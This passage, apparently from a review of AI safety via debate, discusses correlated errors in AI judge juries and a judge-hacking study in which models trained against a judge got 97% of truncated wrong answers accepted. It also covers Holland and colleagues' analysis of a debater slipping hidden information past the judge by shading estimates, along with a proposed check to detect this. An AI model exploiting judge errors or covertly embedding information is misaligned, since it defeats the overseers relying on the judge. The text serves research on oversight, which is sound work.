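AI juries seem to be closer to that worst case. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how often copies of one model, acting as judges outside debate, made the same errors. A correlation of 1 means that the copies always err together, and 0 means that their errors are independent. On one test set, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for juries of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for juries of MiniMax models. By a standard formula, nine jurors with a correlation of 0.95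 reduce random error about as much as 1.05 independent jurors would, and nine with a correlation of 0.7 about as much as 1.4. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent, at least when every juror had the same prompt.

A judge's predictable errors can be very simple. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained models against an AI judge without debate. In one run, the judge accepted 97% of a class of wrong answers even though a length limit had cut them short.

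The formal protocols don't solve this, partly because they use human judgement to define what is correct. In the caffeine example for doubly-efficient debate, if three quarters of people wrongly see a flaw in a study, Alice wins by predicting three quarters, and a sound study stays out of the review. In prover-estimator debate, the last round compares Bob's estimate with a human judgement. If Bob correctly gives a false claim a 5% chance of being true but the judge believes it, Alice can gain 0.95 by saying his estimate was too low, so training would teach Bob to predict the judge's mistake.

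A stable argument gives some protection. In the drug example, misjudging one of the 12 studies doesn't overturn the majority. But if several studies use the same method and the judge misunderstands it, the judge may misjudge all of them.

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked whether debate could tolerate a judge who answers some questions wrongly. They distinguished errors on a random set of questions from errors on an arbitrary set of limited size. The second kind should be harder to tolerate, because the errors may be on exactly the questions a dishonest debater needs the judge to get wrong. Their 2026 paper still lists systematic human error as a problem for future protocols.

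### What else a correct debate can convey

A judge who reaches the right verdict may still form a belief from the transcript that the debate never tested. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice correctly argues that it is. She could prove it in several ways, but she chooses evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance. The judge rightly agrees with her but may also blame the maintenance crew.

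Under zero-sum scoring, Bob has no reason to object to the hint, because he wins only by showing that the bridge is safe, and the cause of the damage doesn't affect whether it is. Alice also doesn't have to say anything false.

Holland and colleagues study a mathematical model based on doubly-efficient debate, in which Alice gives a probability at every step of a computation. They prove that she faces a trade-off between winning and conveying such extra information. She can shift all her estimates slightly up or down, depending on a fact the debate is not about. An honest Bob has to allow for small random errors, so he lets these shifts pass, and Alice wins about as often as she would without them. Each estimate reveals very little, but the total grows with the number of steps. Larger shifts reveal more, but Bob is more likely to catch them, so Alice wins less often. With shifts of intermediate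 size, she can convey a substantial amount without giving up her chance of winning.

The result is more limited than the bridge example suggests. With the theorem's constants, Alice can be sure of escaping notice only if she shades each estimate by less than about 0.04 percentage points. At that rate, the transcript would need millions of steps to reveal much, which is possible for a computation but not for a debate that a person reads. The theorem also measures only how much the transcript reveals, not whether the judge notices the hidden fact or draws a false conclusion. In the model, the hidden fact is true, so a judge who worked it out would be better informed. Showing that Alice can plant a false belief would require a model of how the judge interprets the evidence.

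Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob challenge a pattern of estimates as well as a single one. He would check whether Alice's estimates over a run of recent steps tend to err in the same direction. Suppose honest estimates are typically off by five points in either direction. Nobody could detect a two-point bias in one estimate. Over 100 estimates, however, the random errors largely cancel and leave an average error of about half a point, so a two-point bias would be easy to detect.

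With this check, an honest Alice who is right still wins at least 60% of the time in their model, while an Alice who leans by more than the detectable amount wins less than 1% of the time. A longer run of steps makes smaller leans detectable without changing the debaters' work at each step, but it gives the judge more to verify when Bob raises a challenge.

The check detects only a consistent bias in numerical estimates. It would not catch Alice in the bridge debate, because choosing the maintenance evidence doesn't make any of her estimates wrong. Holland and colleagues present the check as a first step and don't claim that it keeps other information out of the transcript. They also mention shorter debates, less precise reporting and limits on who can read the transcript, though each could affect whether the verdict is right. A judge who wants to know what damaged the bridge would do better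 to hold a separate debate on that question, in which Bob would be rewarded for challenging Alice's explanation.
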